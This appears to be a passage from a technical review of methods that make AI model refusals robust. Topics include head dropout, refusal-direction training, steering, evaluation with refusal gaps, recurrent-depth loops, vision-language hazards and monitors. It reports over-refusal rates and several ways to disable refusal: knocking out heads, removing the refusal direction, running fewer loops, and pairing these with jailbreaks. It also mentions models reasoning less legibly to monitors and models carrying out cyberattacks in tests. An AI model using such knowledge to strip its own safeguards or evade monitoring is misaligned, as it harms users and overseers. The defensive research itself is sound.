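If refusal depends on a few attention heads, anything that disturbs those heads can disable it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that four chat models became much less safe when a small fraction of their heads stopped working. The paper's remedy, Attention Head-level Dropout (AHD), switches heads off at random during training so that the model has to learn to refuse without relying on any particular one.

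For each harmful training example, AHD drops every head with a probability of one half and doubles the output of those that remain, which keeps the average output the same. Suppose that any one of *k* heads is enough to trigger a refusal. If *k* is 1, the model fails to refuse half of the time during training. If *k* is 8, all eight heads must drop out together, which happens once in 256 times. Training therefore rewards the model for spreading refusal widely. The full objective is

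loss = 0.2 × (error on refusals, with dropout) + 0.8 × (error on harmless answers, without dropout)

The refusals were the model's own answers to 256 harmful instructions, and the harmless answers were its own replies to Alpaca instructions. After training, harmfulness rose much more slowly as the researchers disabled more attention heads.

Under four automated jailbreaks, the original models gave harmful answers 38 to 100 percent of the time. AHD reduced this to 2 percent or less in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen, and to between 1 and 21 percent in Qwen2. Scores on seven ability tests fell by at most 2.5 points, and a few rose. Refusal rates for difficult harmless requests changed by about 2 points or less, so Llama 2 still refused about 80 percent of them.

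Huang and colleagues compare AHD with the original models, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training on refusals. Training on the same examples without dropout would show how much the dropout adds. They do report that lower dropout rates could lead to overfitting and a notable loss of ability.

Xie and colleagues apply a similar idea to the refusal direction. Their method, DeepRefusal, removes the activation's component along the direction at random layers and tokens during training:

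*h*′ = *h* − *q* (*h* · *r*) *r*, where *q* is randomly 0 or 1

DeepRefusal trains the model to refuse even when part of the usual refusal signal is missing, and to recover after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. It lowered attack success by about 95 percent across four model families and six attacks. Of the methods here, it comes closest to imitating a signal weakened by load, but Xie and colleagues tested it on attacks, without long contexts or tools.

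### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in how much data they need and how easily an engineer can undo them:

| Method | Data | Computation | How to undo it | Load in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSI | 50 pairs of instructions | No training | Subtract the added matrix | None |
| Circuit breakers | Harmful texts and ordinary conversations | LoRA training | Remove the LoRA matrices | Function definitions, images |
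| SafeReAct | Harmful prompts, about 1,000 reasoning examples | 300 LoRA steps on one GPU | Remove the LoRA matrices | The model's own reasoning |
| AHD | 256 harmful instructions, plus harmless ones | Fine-tuning | Restore the old weights | None |

The evidence in the last column is the weakest. SafeReAct's models reason before they answer, but Li and colleagues did not vary the length of the reasoning. Circuit breakers were tested with function definitions after training on examples of function calls, so that result shows what training for a particular load can do.

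Training only on chat refusals is less dependable. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of how models decide whether to use a tool, fine-tuned several models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless ones with ordinary answers. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the refusals carried over to tool calls and the models still made 95 to 99 percent of the harmless calls. In other runs, Qwen2.5 7B repeated tool-call tokens, while Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stopped calling tools for harmless requests. Each result comes from a single training run.

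Strengthening refusal in the weights may also fail to prevent many harmful tool calls. When Gupta and colleagues restored the refusal score during tool use, most unsafe calls remained in four of their five models, and ROSI strengthens much the same signal. Training for agents should therefore use examples that include tool specifications, and it should score the tool call as well as the written answer.

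Steering is still the better way to begin, because an engineer can try several layers and strengths in an afternoon and undo a bad choice immediately. Once constant steering works across the expected prompts, ROSI or a similar weight edit can make it permanent. If steering works only with a gate that decides when to apply it, the engineer can keep the gate or train the model to make that distinction itself. A monitor is another option. In the circuit-breaker study, a small probe that stopped generation when it detected harm reduced Llama 3 8B's average rate of harmful responses from 33 percent to 7 percent, while training reduced it to 3 percent. The probe caused as much over-refusal as the training, but an engineer can adjust its threshold without changing the model's weights.

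## Testing whether the protection works and what it costs

Whether the engineer steered activations, boosted attention or changed the weights, the test has to show that the model again refuses harmful requests under load and, under the same load, still answers harmless ones normally.

### A test plan

The plan needs four groups of requests: harmful and harmless ones, each with and without load. Each harmful request needs a harmless partner on the same topic, as in fitting a direction, but the pairs must be different from those used for the fitting. Both requests in a pair should include the same tool specifications, documents or images.

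The engineer tests all four groups with the remedy and with three baselines. The first baseline is the unsteered model, which shows how much refusal the load removes. The second is a safety prompt, which shows whether a simpler method works as well. For agents, SafeKeep, which needs no access to activations, can serve the same purpose. The third is a random direction of the same length, the usual control for steering.

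Suppose the percentages of requests refused came out like this:

| | Harmful, alone | Harmful, under load | Harmless, alone | Harmless, under load | Gap under load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 95 | 40 | 2 | 3 | 37 |
| Safety prompt | 97 | 60 | 4 | 6 | 54 |
| Random direction | 94 | 45 | 2 | 8 | 37 |
| Remedy A | 96 | 85 | 3 | 8 | 77 |
| Remedy B | 98 | 90 | 5 | 65 | 25 |

The last column is the refusal gap:

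refusal gap = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

The gap between a model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests is zero if it refuses everything or nothing. Under load, Remedy B refuses more harmful requests than the other remedies do, but it tells them apart from harmless ones less well than the unsteered model does. Without load it refuses only 5 percent of harmless requests, so testing only in plain chat would not have revealed the problem.

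The engineer should count both refusals and how often the model gives real help with a harmful request, in words or through a tool call, because a model can refuse in words and still make the forbidden call. A drop in harmful calls may only reflect malformed output, as it did when Pan and colleagues steered hard against the schema direction. The engineer should also measure task ability separately, under the same load and with checkable answers, because a model can accept a harmless request and then do it badly.

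The method of counting refusals can change the result. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled a reasoning model's answers to 50 harmful requests. A search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" recognised only 36 percent of the refusals, while a Llama Guard model recognised 84 percent. The phrase search never counted a compliant answer as a refusal, so it would have made this model look much less safe than it was. An engineer can check any counting method with little work by hand-labelling a sample of answers from each of the four groups.

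### Why the harmless half matters

In most services, harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, and that a remedy raises correct refusals from 50 to 90 percent and over-refusal from 1 to 4 percent:

| Per 1,000 requests | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, out of 10 | 5 | 9 | +4 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 990 | about 10 | about 40 | about +30 |

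The refusal gap rises from 49 to 86 points, which looks excellent. But the model now turns away about seven more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, the price is

extra harmless refusals per harmful answer prevented = (1 − *p*) × rise in over-refusal / (*p* × rise in correct refusals)

With *p* at 0.01, this comes to 7.4 harmless answers blocked for each harmful one stopped. If a tenth of the requests were harmful, the same remedy would stop 40 more harmful answers and block 27 more harmless ones, or about 0.7 blocked for each one stopped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is. Annoying thirty users may be justified if it stops four sets of instructions for making a weapon, but probably not if it stops only four rude poems.

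Small changes in over-refusal matter, but measuring them takes many requests. A rise from 1 refusal to 4 in 100 harmless requests could easily be chance, while the same increase in rate over 500 requests, from 5 refusals to 20, would be fairly convincing.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, show how far a test without harmless requests can mislead. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes from JailbreakBench and gave them to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first as plain text and then in an altered format. The table gives the percentage refused:

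| Model | Plain: harmful / harmless | Altered: harmful / harmless | Gap, plain → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 / 10 | 99 / 99 | 82 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 / 11 | 91 / 30 | 81 → 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 / 16 | 93 / 48 | 79 → 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 / 1 | 91 / 63 | 37 → 28 |

In the altered format, Llama refused harmful and harmless requests equally often, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. A test using only harmful requests would miss this, because all four models look safe on those requests and Llama looks safest. In a second altered format, Llama's refusal rate was still 18 points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

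The altered prompts also contained a template that announced the format, so Zhang and colleagues tested the template with ordinary text as a control. The template caused the loss in two of the models, and the altered characters caused it in a third. This control serves the same purpose as the filler and role prompts in the tool experiments. It is just as useful for testing a remedy, since a safety rule placed in an elaborate wrapper might change refusals because of the wrapper rather than the rule.

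They also checked how much of the difference between models could be noise. Repeating a condition changed the gap by 1 to 6 points. In their simulation, four identical models typically differed by about 4 points on harmful requests in the altered format, while the real models differed by 8. A 3-point lead for one remedy over another on 100 requests is therefore weak evidence that it works better.

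Testing only harmful requests can also hide improvements. When Zhang and colleagues followed one model through three stages of further training, its refusal rate for harmful requests in the altered format went from 99 to 94 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. But the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from 20 to 46 points, because it refused fewer harmless ones. The automatic judge they tried for detecting successful jailbreaks was not useful here because it flagged 61 to 70 percent of the answers to plain harmless requests.

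### When computation runs short

Load adds material that competes with the request. Recurrent-depth models, which reuse the same layers several times and can stop early, make it possible to test the opposite, giving the request less processing while leaving the prompt unchanged. If *h*ₖ is the internal state after *k* passes, or loops, and *x* is the input, then

*h*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*h*ₖ, *x*)

Here *f* is the shared block of layers. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (October 2026), Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured how running fewer loops affects refusal. Their main models, from the Ouro family, normally run four loops. They have 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters, which makes them smaller than most models in this literature.

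The tests used 260 harmful and 200 harmless requests, along with 120 school mathematics problems. Models often produce broken text after few loops, and a judge can mistake rambling on a dangerous topic for harmful help. The researchers therefore discarded answers in which more than a quarter of the three-word sequences were repeats, or in which the same word too often appeared twice in a row. Results are in percent:

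| Model and loops | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harmful requests given real help | Mathematics solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, 4 | 87.3 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 77.5 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, 2 | 70.5 | 6.2 | 20.5 | 69.2 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, 1 | 30.6 | 17.3 | 62.2 | 30.8 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, 4 | 88.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 80.0 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, 1 | 59.6 | 13.3 | 34.4 | 51.7 |

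At two loops, the smaller model kept 89 percent of its accuracy in mathematics but helped with harmful requests more than five times as often. A company that tested only mathematics would miss this increase and think it had found a cheap way to run the model.

Shorter or less fluent answers could have distorted these figures, so the researchers repeated the test in two other ways. They cut every answer to the same length, and they compared the probabilities of a fixed complying sentence and a fixed refusal without generating any text. The probabilities showed the same effect in both Ouro-1.4B models but no effect in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. When the researchers removed two of the 28 layers from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model, it kept 89 percent of its refusal gap but only 63 percent of its task ability. This is the opposite of the Ouro pattern, so a general shortage of computation does not explain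 why the Ouro models lost refusal first.

Since a probe could still detect harm after one loop, adding the refusal direction back seemed a promising repair. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking it raised refusals of harmful requests from 32 to 91 percent and cut harmful help from 68 to 9 percent. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 49 to 69 percent. The refusal gaps, in percentage points, show how much discrimination came back in each model:

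| Model at one loop | Gap without steering | Gap with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | −17 | +22 |
| Ouro-1.4B | −10 | −5 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | +35 | +37 |

Only Ouro-1.4B-Thinking regained a real ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the other two models, steering raised refusals of both by similar amounts. Even Ouro-1.4B-Thinking recovered only partially. It refused 69 percent of harmless requests, which leaves it of little use, whereas at full depth its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests differ by 83 points.

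In the control test, a random vector of the same length moved the gap in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking from −17 to −5, so disturbing the model in any direction accounts for perhaps 12 of the 39 points gained. Azizi and colleagues conclude that the change is specific to the refusal direction, and most of it seems to be. The starting gap of −17 is puzzling because the main results imply +13 for the same model at one loop. The two experiments presumably used different prompts or filtering, so comparisons within each one are safer than comparisons between them.

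Running more loops on harmful requests did not solve the problem either. The models' own rule for stopping early treated harmful and harmless requests almost identically. The researchers then simulated a gate that identified every harmful request correctly and could set one depth for harmful requests and another for the rest. In Ouro-1.4B, this gate changed the refusal gap by between −6 and +11 points compared with a single fixed depth. Perfect detection helped little because harmful requests differed in the depth they needed. A gate in any system has a similar limit, since it can only be as effective as the intervention it switches on.

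Training worked better. The researchers trained three LoRA versions of Ouro-1.4B on the same refusal data. One version learned from the output of the last loop, another from a weighted mixture of all the loops, and the third from one loop chosen at random for each example. These are the results after a single loop:

| Training | Harmful requests given real help | Harmless refused | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
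| None | 27.0% | 40.0% | 26 |
| Last loop | 0.9% | 86.5% | 12 |
| Mixture of loops | 0.9% | 92.6% | 7 |
| Random loop | 0.8% | 58.5% | 40 |

The three trained versions were indistinguishable on harmful requests, but random-loop training did better on harmless ones. This difference held when the researchers repeated the last-loop and random-loop training with three random seeds. Random-loop training also left mathematics accuracy at full depth unchanged at 78.3 percent. However, it raised the share of harmless requests the model refused at two loops from 15.1 to 27.5 percent.

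By analogy, varying the load during training might help refusals survive different amounts of load, but Azizi and colleagues varied only the number of loops, so this is untested. They did find that a jailbreak and fewer loops together can weaken refusal more than either does alone. In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a jailbreak at full depth raised the rate of harmful help from 8 to 72 percent, running one loop without the jailbreak raised it to 45 percent, and doing both raised it to 83 percent. Testing a defence against load and against attacks separately would miss such combined effects.

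### Side effects on other behaviours

A remedy can pass all of these tests and still make the model more flattering or change its political opinions. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, built a benchmark for such effects from 18 datasets, which cover nine kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Complying with harmful requests |
| Explicit bias | Agreeing with toxic statements about groups of people |
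| Implicit bias | Giving stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Contradicting or going beyond the text in the prompt |
| Extrinsic hallucination | Making unsupported factual claims |
| Social behaviours | Flattery, favouring a brand, posing as a person, prolonging the conversation |
| Reasoning | Easy and expert-level questions, and questions on long documents |
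| Epistemic integrity | Believing common misconceptions, or altering a user's opinion when rewording it |
| Normative judgment | Everyday moral judgments and political views |

They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to suppress refusal, to reduce each kind of hallucination and to reduce each kind of bias, then measured all the other behaviours. They used five methods:

| Method | How it finds the direction | How it changes the activations |
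|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference-in-means | Removes the component along the direction |
| ACE | Difference-in-means | Sets the component to its average in the contrasting examples |
| CAA | Difference-in-means on multiple-choice questions | Adds a multiple of the direction after the instruction |
| PCA | Main direction of variation in the activations | Adds a multiple at one layer |
| LAT | Main direction of variation in differences between random pairs | Adds a multiple at several layers |

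The benchmark scores the intended change by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

effectiveness = average of (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Raising a score from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as 0.5 because it closes half the distance to a perfect score. Siu and colleagues call side effects entanglement. To calculate it, they square the change in score on each unrelated dataset, average the squares and take the square root. If three datasets stay the same and a fourth falls by 20 points, entanglement is √(400/4), or 10. A rise of 20 points would give the same figure, because entanglement measures how much steering changes the scores, whether they improve or worsen.

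The largest side effects were on social behaviours, which deteriorated by up to 76 percent. Suppressing refusal made models more prone to flattery and to prolonging conversations, and lowered scores for everyday morality by up to 26 percent. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 25 percent to the right or 28 percent to the left, depending on the model. Reasoning changed least, with an average entanglement below 2 percent in every case. Tests on long documents also found little change.

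No method was best for every behavior. DIM and ACE had the strongest effects on refusal and bias, while PCA and LAT sometimes did better on hallucination. Two methods used for the same purpose could have opposite side effects. For example, when the researchers steered Llama against extrinsic hallucination, PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination, while CAA increased it.

Two safeguards reduced the side effects. The standard setup filters out any combination of layer and strength that changes the model's predictions on harmless instructions too much, and removing this filter often more than doubled entanglement. The alternative, a gate based on CAST, was as effective for refusal as the unfiltered methods and kept entanglement close to the filtered level. The gate did poorly on bias because the bias questions resembled the harmless instructions used to set it, and the gate opened too often.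 Even with the gate, steering Llama against intrinsic hallucination left it partly jailbroken, more openly biased and worse at moral judgments.

Siu and colleagues only suppressed refusal and never strengthened it, which is the most important gap for anyone trying to preserve refusals. They argue that adding a refusal vector makes a model refuse everything, and that their models already complied with fewer than 5 percent of harmful requests. Both reasons for not strengthening refusal are sound when the vector is added constantly in plain chat. Under load, however, models comply with harmful requests much more often, and a gate or AlphaSteer can avoid most of the blanket refusals. The side effects of strengthening refusal under load therefore need a separate test, and they may not be the reverse of those from suppressing it.

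The stable reasoning results also call for some caution, because the models had to answer at once, in at most 64 tokens, and the main reasoning tests were multiple-choice. In the AlphaSteer experiments, a constant refusal vector ruined Qwen2.5 7B's performance on math problems that required worked solutions. Siu and colleagues' filter probably explains much of the difference, but short answers can also hide failures that appear only in longer work. Capping the Assistant Axis and SKOP both preserved mathematical ability much better than the constant vector did, but the capping tests left out tool use and the SKOP tests left out refusals.

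Steering a model for an unrelated purpose can also weaken its refusals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examines this risk with vectors for traits such as openness. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) tries to reduce it by removing the harmful part of the vector.

### Refusal in written reasoning

Reasoning models complicate the test because the text they write before answering becomes part of the context for the answer. Yang and colleagues separated the effects of this text and the activations in an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. They shifted its activations along the refusal direction, away from refusal, and measured how often its decision changed.

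Pushing the model's activations changed fewer than half of its decisions when its original reasoning stayed in place, and nearly all of them when it wrote new reasoning during the push. The researchers then switched off the push and gave the model only the new reasoning, and about half of the decisions still changed. The written reasoning therefore partly determines the decision, and it can still affect it after the activations have returned to normal.

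One direction was enough to control the model almost completely, provided that it could also shape the reasoning. This fits the finding by Wang, Miehling and colleagues that a single direction can control safety refusals in models that answer immediately. But one direction cannot reliably override reasoning that already points the other way. Adding the refusal direction only when the answer begins may therefore not produce a refusal if the model has already spent several paragraphs planning to comply.

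This is compatible with the refusal cliff, where reasoning does not secure a refusal. Reasoning can support refusal in some cases but not all, and Yang and colleagues studied only requests that their model normally refused, which left out the cases where a cliff would matter most.

Tests should therefore have the model write its own reasoning from the start with the remedy switched on, because reusing reasoning from the unsteered model could make a good remedy look weak. The evidence comes from one model and from steering away from refusal, so we don't yet know how much written reasoning weakens the effect of steering towards refusal. The researchers also noticed that the original reasoning included long passages about ethics that were missing from the steered reasoning, but they did not test whether those passages caused the refusals.

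### What developers use

Developers of the strongest models can read their own models' activations, and at least one does so in production. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's monitors for its deployed models are based on tools that translate internal activity into text. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

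Part of the motivation is that a model's written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, such as cyberattacks its models carried out on real systems during tests. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

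A monitor's mistakes can do less harm than a steering method's. With the rates in the earlier example, a monitor would flag about 49 of every 1,000 requests, of which 9 would be harmful. If it blocked all of them, 40 users with harmless requests would lose their answers. If it sent them to a slower check instead, most of those users would only have to wait. Steering changes the answer, so a false alarm damages it immediately.

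The steering studies described so far were research experiments, mostly on open-weight models. None reports that a developer steers a deployed model to keep it refusing harmful requests, though some developers may already do this without publishing it.

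## Where vision-language models lose the safety signal

Most of the experiments so far gave models only text. A vision-language model also receives images, so the harm in a request can lie in the words, the picture, or only the combination of the two.

### From pixels to visual tokens

The model first divides an image into small squares. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns the squares into vectors, and a further step converts these to the same length as the text vectors. The resulting visual tokens join the text tokens in the sequence and pass through the same layers.

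Gemma 4 divides an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and merges each block of nine into one visual token covering 48 by 48 pixels. An image of 960 by 672 pixels becomes 20 × 14 = 280 tokens. The three main models studied in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) turn an image into at most 256, 1,280 or 1,792 visual tokens. A warning sign in the background may occupy only a few of them.

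Developers usually build a vision-language model from a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful text, and its refusals still seem to depend mostly on words. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, five of ten models refused more than 90 percent of openly harmful written requests, whatever image came with them. When the image was harmful and the question was harmless, nine of the ten refused less than 26 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than the results for a neutral question that left all the harm to the image, because a harmless question about a disturbing photograph often deserves an answer. With the neutral question, the models refused 61 to 100 percent of the time when the image contained harmful writing, but 10 to 93 percent of the time when it showed a harmful scene.

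### The effect of a blank image

Even a blank image can change whether a vision-language model refuses a request. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white rectangle to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 17 open-weight models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings.

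To separate caution from discrimination, they used two quantities from signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests refused and *F* the share of harmless ones. The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. Then

separation = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold = −½ (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

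A model that refuses 84 percent of harmful requests and 16 percent of harmless ones has a separation of 2 and a threshold of 0. If these rates rise to 98 and 50 percent, the separation is still about 2, but the threshold falls to about −1. The model now refuses more requests of both kinds but distinguishes between them about as well as before.

The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in ten and looser in seven. These four show the range, in percent refused:

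| Model | Harmful: text only → blank image | Harmless: text only → blank image | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 90.1 → 96.8 | 40.0 → 74.1 | 50 → 23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.9 → 92.5 | 4.5 → 15.6 | 72 → 77 |
| MiMo-VL 7B, reasoning on | 90.7 → 71.0 | 22.9 → 3.0 | 68 → 68 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, "Clean" version | 61.8 → 29.3 | 20.9 → 4.8 | 41 → 25 |

Photographs moved most models in the same direction and by a similar amount. Zhang and colleagues compared images with neutral text of the same token length in 15 settings. In 11 of them, the text had a much smaller effect or the opposite effect, so added length usually doesn't explain the change.

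In most settings the image came after the request, so it could not change how the model processed the words of the request, because information flows only forwards. Refusals still changed. Preventing later tokens from attending to the image removed all or part of the change in four of the five models tested. The image therefore seems to affect the decision to refuse after the model has read the request. An engineer who sets a gate's threshold on text alone should check it again with an image attached, even an irrelevant one.

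### Hazards that models see but miss

A blank image contains no evidence of harm, so it cannot show what happens to such evidence inside the model. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues built the benchmark SSU-Bench ("safe + safe → unsafe") to study this. It consists of pairs of inputs that differ as little as possible, where each input combines an image with a request. Every image and every request is harmless alone, but one combination in each pair is dangerous.

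In the 57 text pairs, the image stays the same and one word of the request changes. One pair uses a picture of a railing at a cliff edge, with one request about standing behind the railing and the other about standing beyond it. In the 60 image pairs, the request stays the same and only a small region of the image changes, typically under 3 percent of the picture. For example, a traffic light turns red, a crack appears in a helmet, or a detergent pod replaces a sweet on a child's saucer.

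The models had to answer "Yes" if the combination was safe and "No" if it was unsafe. For each image pair, the researchers also asked a perception question about the edited detail, such as whether the traffic light was red. Comparing the two answers shows whether a model missed the hazard or saw it but didn't act on it.

| Image pairs, out of 60 | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | InternVL3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
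| Detail seen correctly in both images | 51 | 48 | 48 |
| Safety verdict correct for both images | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Unsafe image judged safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| … although the model saw the hazard | 19 | 30 | 12 |

In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image safe, it had answered the perception question correctly. In 54 of those 61, it also correctly answered "No" for the safe image, so a habit of saying "Yes" does not explain the correct answers.

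These are yes/no safety judgements, not refusals of malicious requests. The person asking whether to cross the road means no harm, and the best response is a warning. A model could do well on either task and badly on the other, for example by refusing to help any criminal but still recommending the cracked helmet.

### Three stages

To trace the verdict, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used activation patching. They copied the activations at chosen positions and one layer from the safe run into the unsafe one. If *P* is the probability the model gives to "safe", the effect is

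recovery = (*P* after patching − *P* unsafe) / (*P* safe − *P* unsafe)

If *P* is 0.1 for the unsafe input and 0.9 for the safe one, and patching raises the first to 0.7, recovery is 0.6/0.8, or 75 percent. High recovery means that the patched positions carry the verdict at that layer. The results show it moving through the prompt:

```
changed word or image region        early layers
  → text that follows it            middle layers
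  → last token of the prompt        from the "handoff layer" on
```

In the early layers, patching the changed word restored the safe verdict almost completely. Patching the edited image region restored an average of 34 to 57 percent, compared with at most 2 percent for the same number of random visual tokens. The effect then moved to the text after the image. This text is the same in both inputs, so its activations can differ only because of information from the image. Patching the last token did almost nothing until a particular layer and restored 91 to 96 percent of the verdict from there on. For image pairs, this was layer 44 of 64 in Qwen, 18 of 28 in InternVL3 and 26 of 48 in Gemma. For text pairs, it was the same layer or one layer later.

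Attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen positions over a few neighbouring layers, confirmed that the last token gets its information about the hazard mostly from the text between it and the image, including the rest of the request and the chat template. Blocking the last token's attention to the image left at least 92 percent of the difference between the safe and unsafe verdicts, while blocking attention from the text after the image to the image left only 24 to 56 percent.

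At the handoff layer, a single direction encodes the verdict for both text and image evidence. The researchers computed it separately from text pairs and image pairs, using difference-in-means on the last token. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.92, and each could change verdicts on the other kind of pair. Removing the direction in five layers around the handoff left at most 28 percent of the difference between verdicts, while removing random directions left at least 92 percent.

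To test whether the direction represented the word "Yes" rather than safety, the researchers reversed the instruction for Qwen and Gemma so that "Yes" meant unsafe. Adding the original direction at the handoff layer still pushed 110 of 112 verdicts towards safe, which was now "No". The answer to the perception question reached the last token at about the same depth but along a different direction, so a model can represent that the light is red without representing the verdict that crossing is unsafe.

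In the same measurements, when the model missed a hazard, activations in the edited region of the image still moved as far towards "unsafe" as in pairs it judged correctly. In the text after the image, the shift was only 9 to 20 percent of the normal size, compared with 75 to 85 percent when the model answered the perception question about the same images. Of the three faults that can produce a harmful answer under load, this most resembles the one in which recognition fails to reach the point of decision. Here, however, the model has detected a physical detail but has not yet judged it dangerous.

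### Boosting the right visual tokens

If the text after the image draws too little information from the hazard, increasing attention to the hazard should help. The researchers first increased attention to the edited region. This corrected 19 of 59 missed hazards, compared with 10 when they increased attention to random visual tokens. The 59 exclude two of the 61 cases above because the model had also misjudged the safe image in those two.

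In practice nobody marks the hazard in advance, so their method has to find it. For each visual token, it calculates how far the attention heads would push the following text towards "unsafe" if they copied from that token alone:

score of token *j* = sum over layers of (*W*ₒ *W*ᵥ *x*ⱼ) · *d*

Here *x*ⱼ is the token's activation as it enters the attention step, *W*ᵥ and *W*ₒ are the matrices that determine what the heads copy and how they add it to the residual stream, and *d* is the hazard direction in the text that follows the token, estimated from other pairs. The method multiplies the attention weights of the highest-scoring 10 percent of visual tokens by 32 before the softmax rescales them, so a 2 percent share of a head's attention becomes about 40 percent. InstABoost changes attention in the same way but requires a person to mark the important text.

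The researchers chose the settings on half of the image pairs and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. These are the totals for the three models:

| Method | Pairs judged correctly, of 180 | Missed hazards recovered, of 59 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | – |
| Steering the last token towards "unsafe" | 66 | 14 |
| Boosting all visual tokens | 77 | 12 |
| Boosting random visual tokens | 74 | 14 |
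| Requiring more confidence before answering "safe" | 78 | 18 |
| Boosting the selected tokens | 93 | 32 |

The selected boost also produced 15 new false alarms on 142 safe images, compared with 12 for the stricter threshold. Applying the boost after the handoff layer recovered only one hazard, which supports the account of where the information is lost.

The improvement varied by model, with InternVL3 accounting for 18 of the 32 recovered hazards. Gemma judged 29 pairs correctly with the boost, only two more than when random tokens were boosted. The AUROC for separating safe from unsafe inputs rose by just 0.01 to 0.05, so part of the gain probably comes from making the models more likely to flag any input as unsafe. But the method also worked without adjustment on MSSBench, a separate set of 600 pairs with less closely matched images. Across the three models, it caught 274 more unsafe images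 and wrongly flagged 57 more safe ones. Every model still judged fewer than half of the pairs correctly.

The researchers tested the boost on yes/no verdicts. For ordinary answers, they instead steered the models along the verdict direction. This raised the share of answers containing a warning from 42–53 percent to 60–82 percent, while steering along random directions had little effect. With steering, Gemma's answer about the cracked helmet changed from calling it a good choice for a downhill bike ride to telling the user not to wear it. The percentages include answers about safe images, so some of the extra warnings may have been unnecessary.

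### Early safety heads and later understanding

In an earlier paper, *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that vision-language models check for safety in earlier layers, before they have fully understood the input. The paper studies LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2 and Qwen-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters.

To find the attention heads that matter for refusal, researchers computed the dataset version of the Ships score on 100 harmful requests that the model had refused and 100 harmless questions, then discarded heads that ranked highly on both. The remaining heads were mostly in the early layers. Disabling the top five made the models answer an average of 47 percent of the requests they had refused.

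In two-dimensional plots of the activations, harmful and harmless inputs overlapped in the early layers, separated around the middle and mixed again towards the end. Wang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers recognise risks too late for the early safety heads to use the information, and that the last layers, which prepare the wording, express it poorly.

Their method, SASA, feeds the later activation back to an earlier layer. If *e* is a token's activation at the earlier layer and *m* its activation at the middle layer, the new value is

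*e*′ = ((*e* · *m*) / (*m* · *m*)) *m*

Suppose *e* is (3, 1) and *m* is (1, 1). The dot product of *e* and *m* is 4, and the dot product of *m* with itself is 2, so *e*′ is (4/2)*m*, or (2, 2). The result always lies along *m*, so SASA keeps the later layer's direction and uses the earlier layer only to set the length. The model then continues from the earlier layer. A linear probe takes the scores for the first word of the answer as input and blocks the request if it estimates more than a 50 percent chance of harm.

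On MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests with related images, the harmful-response rate fell from 91–99 percent to 0.1–1.3 percent. On VLGuard, which includes harmful images, it fell to 5–10 percent. Scores on three tests of ordinary ability dropped by less than 3 points. The starting rates may be too high, because any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as harmful.

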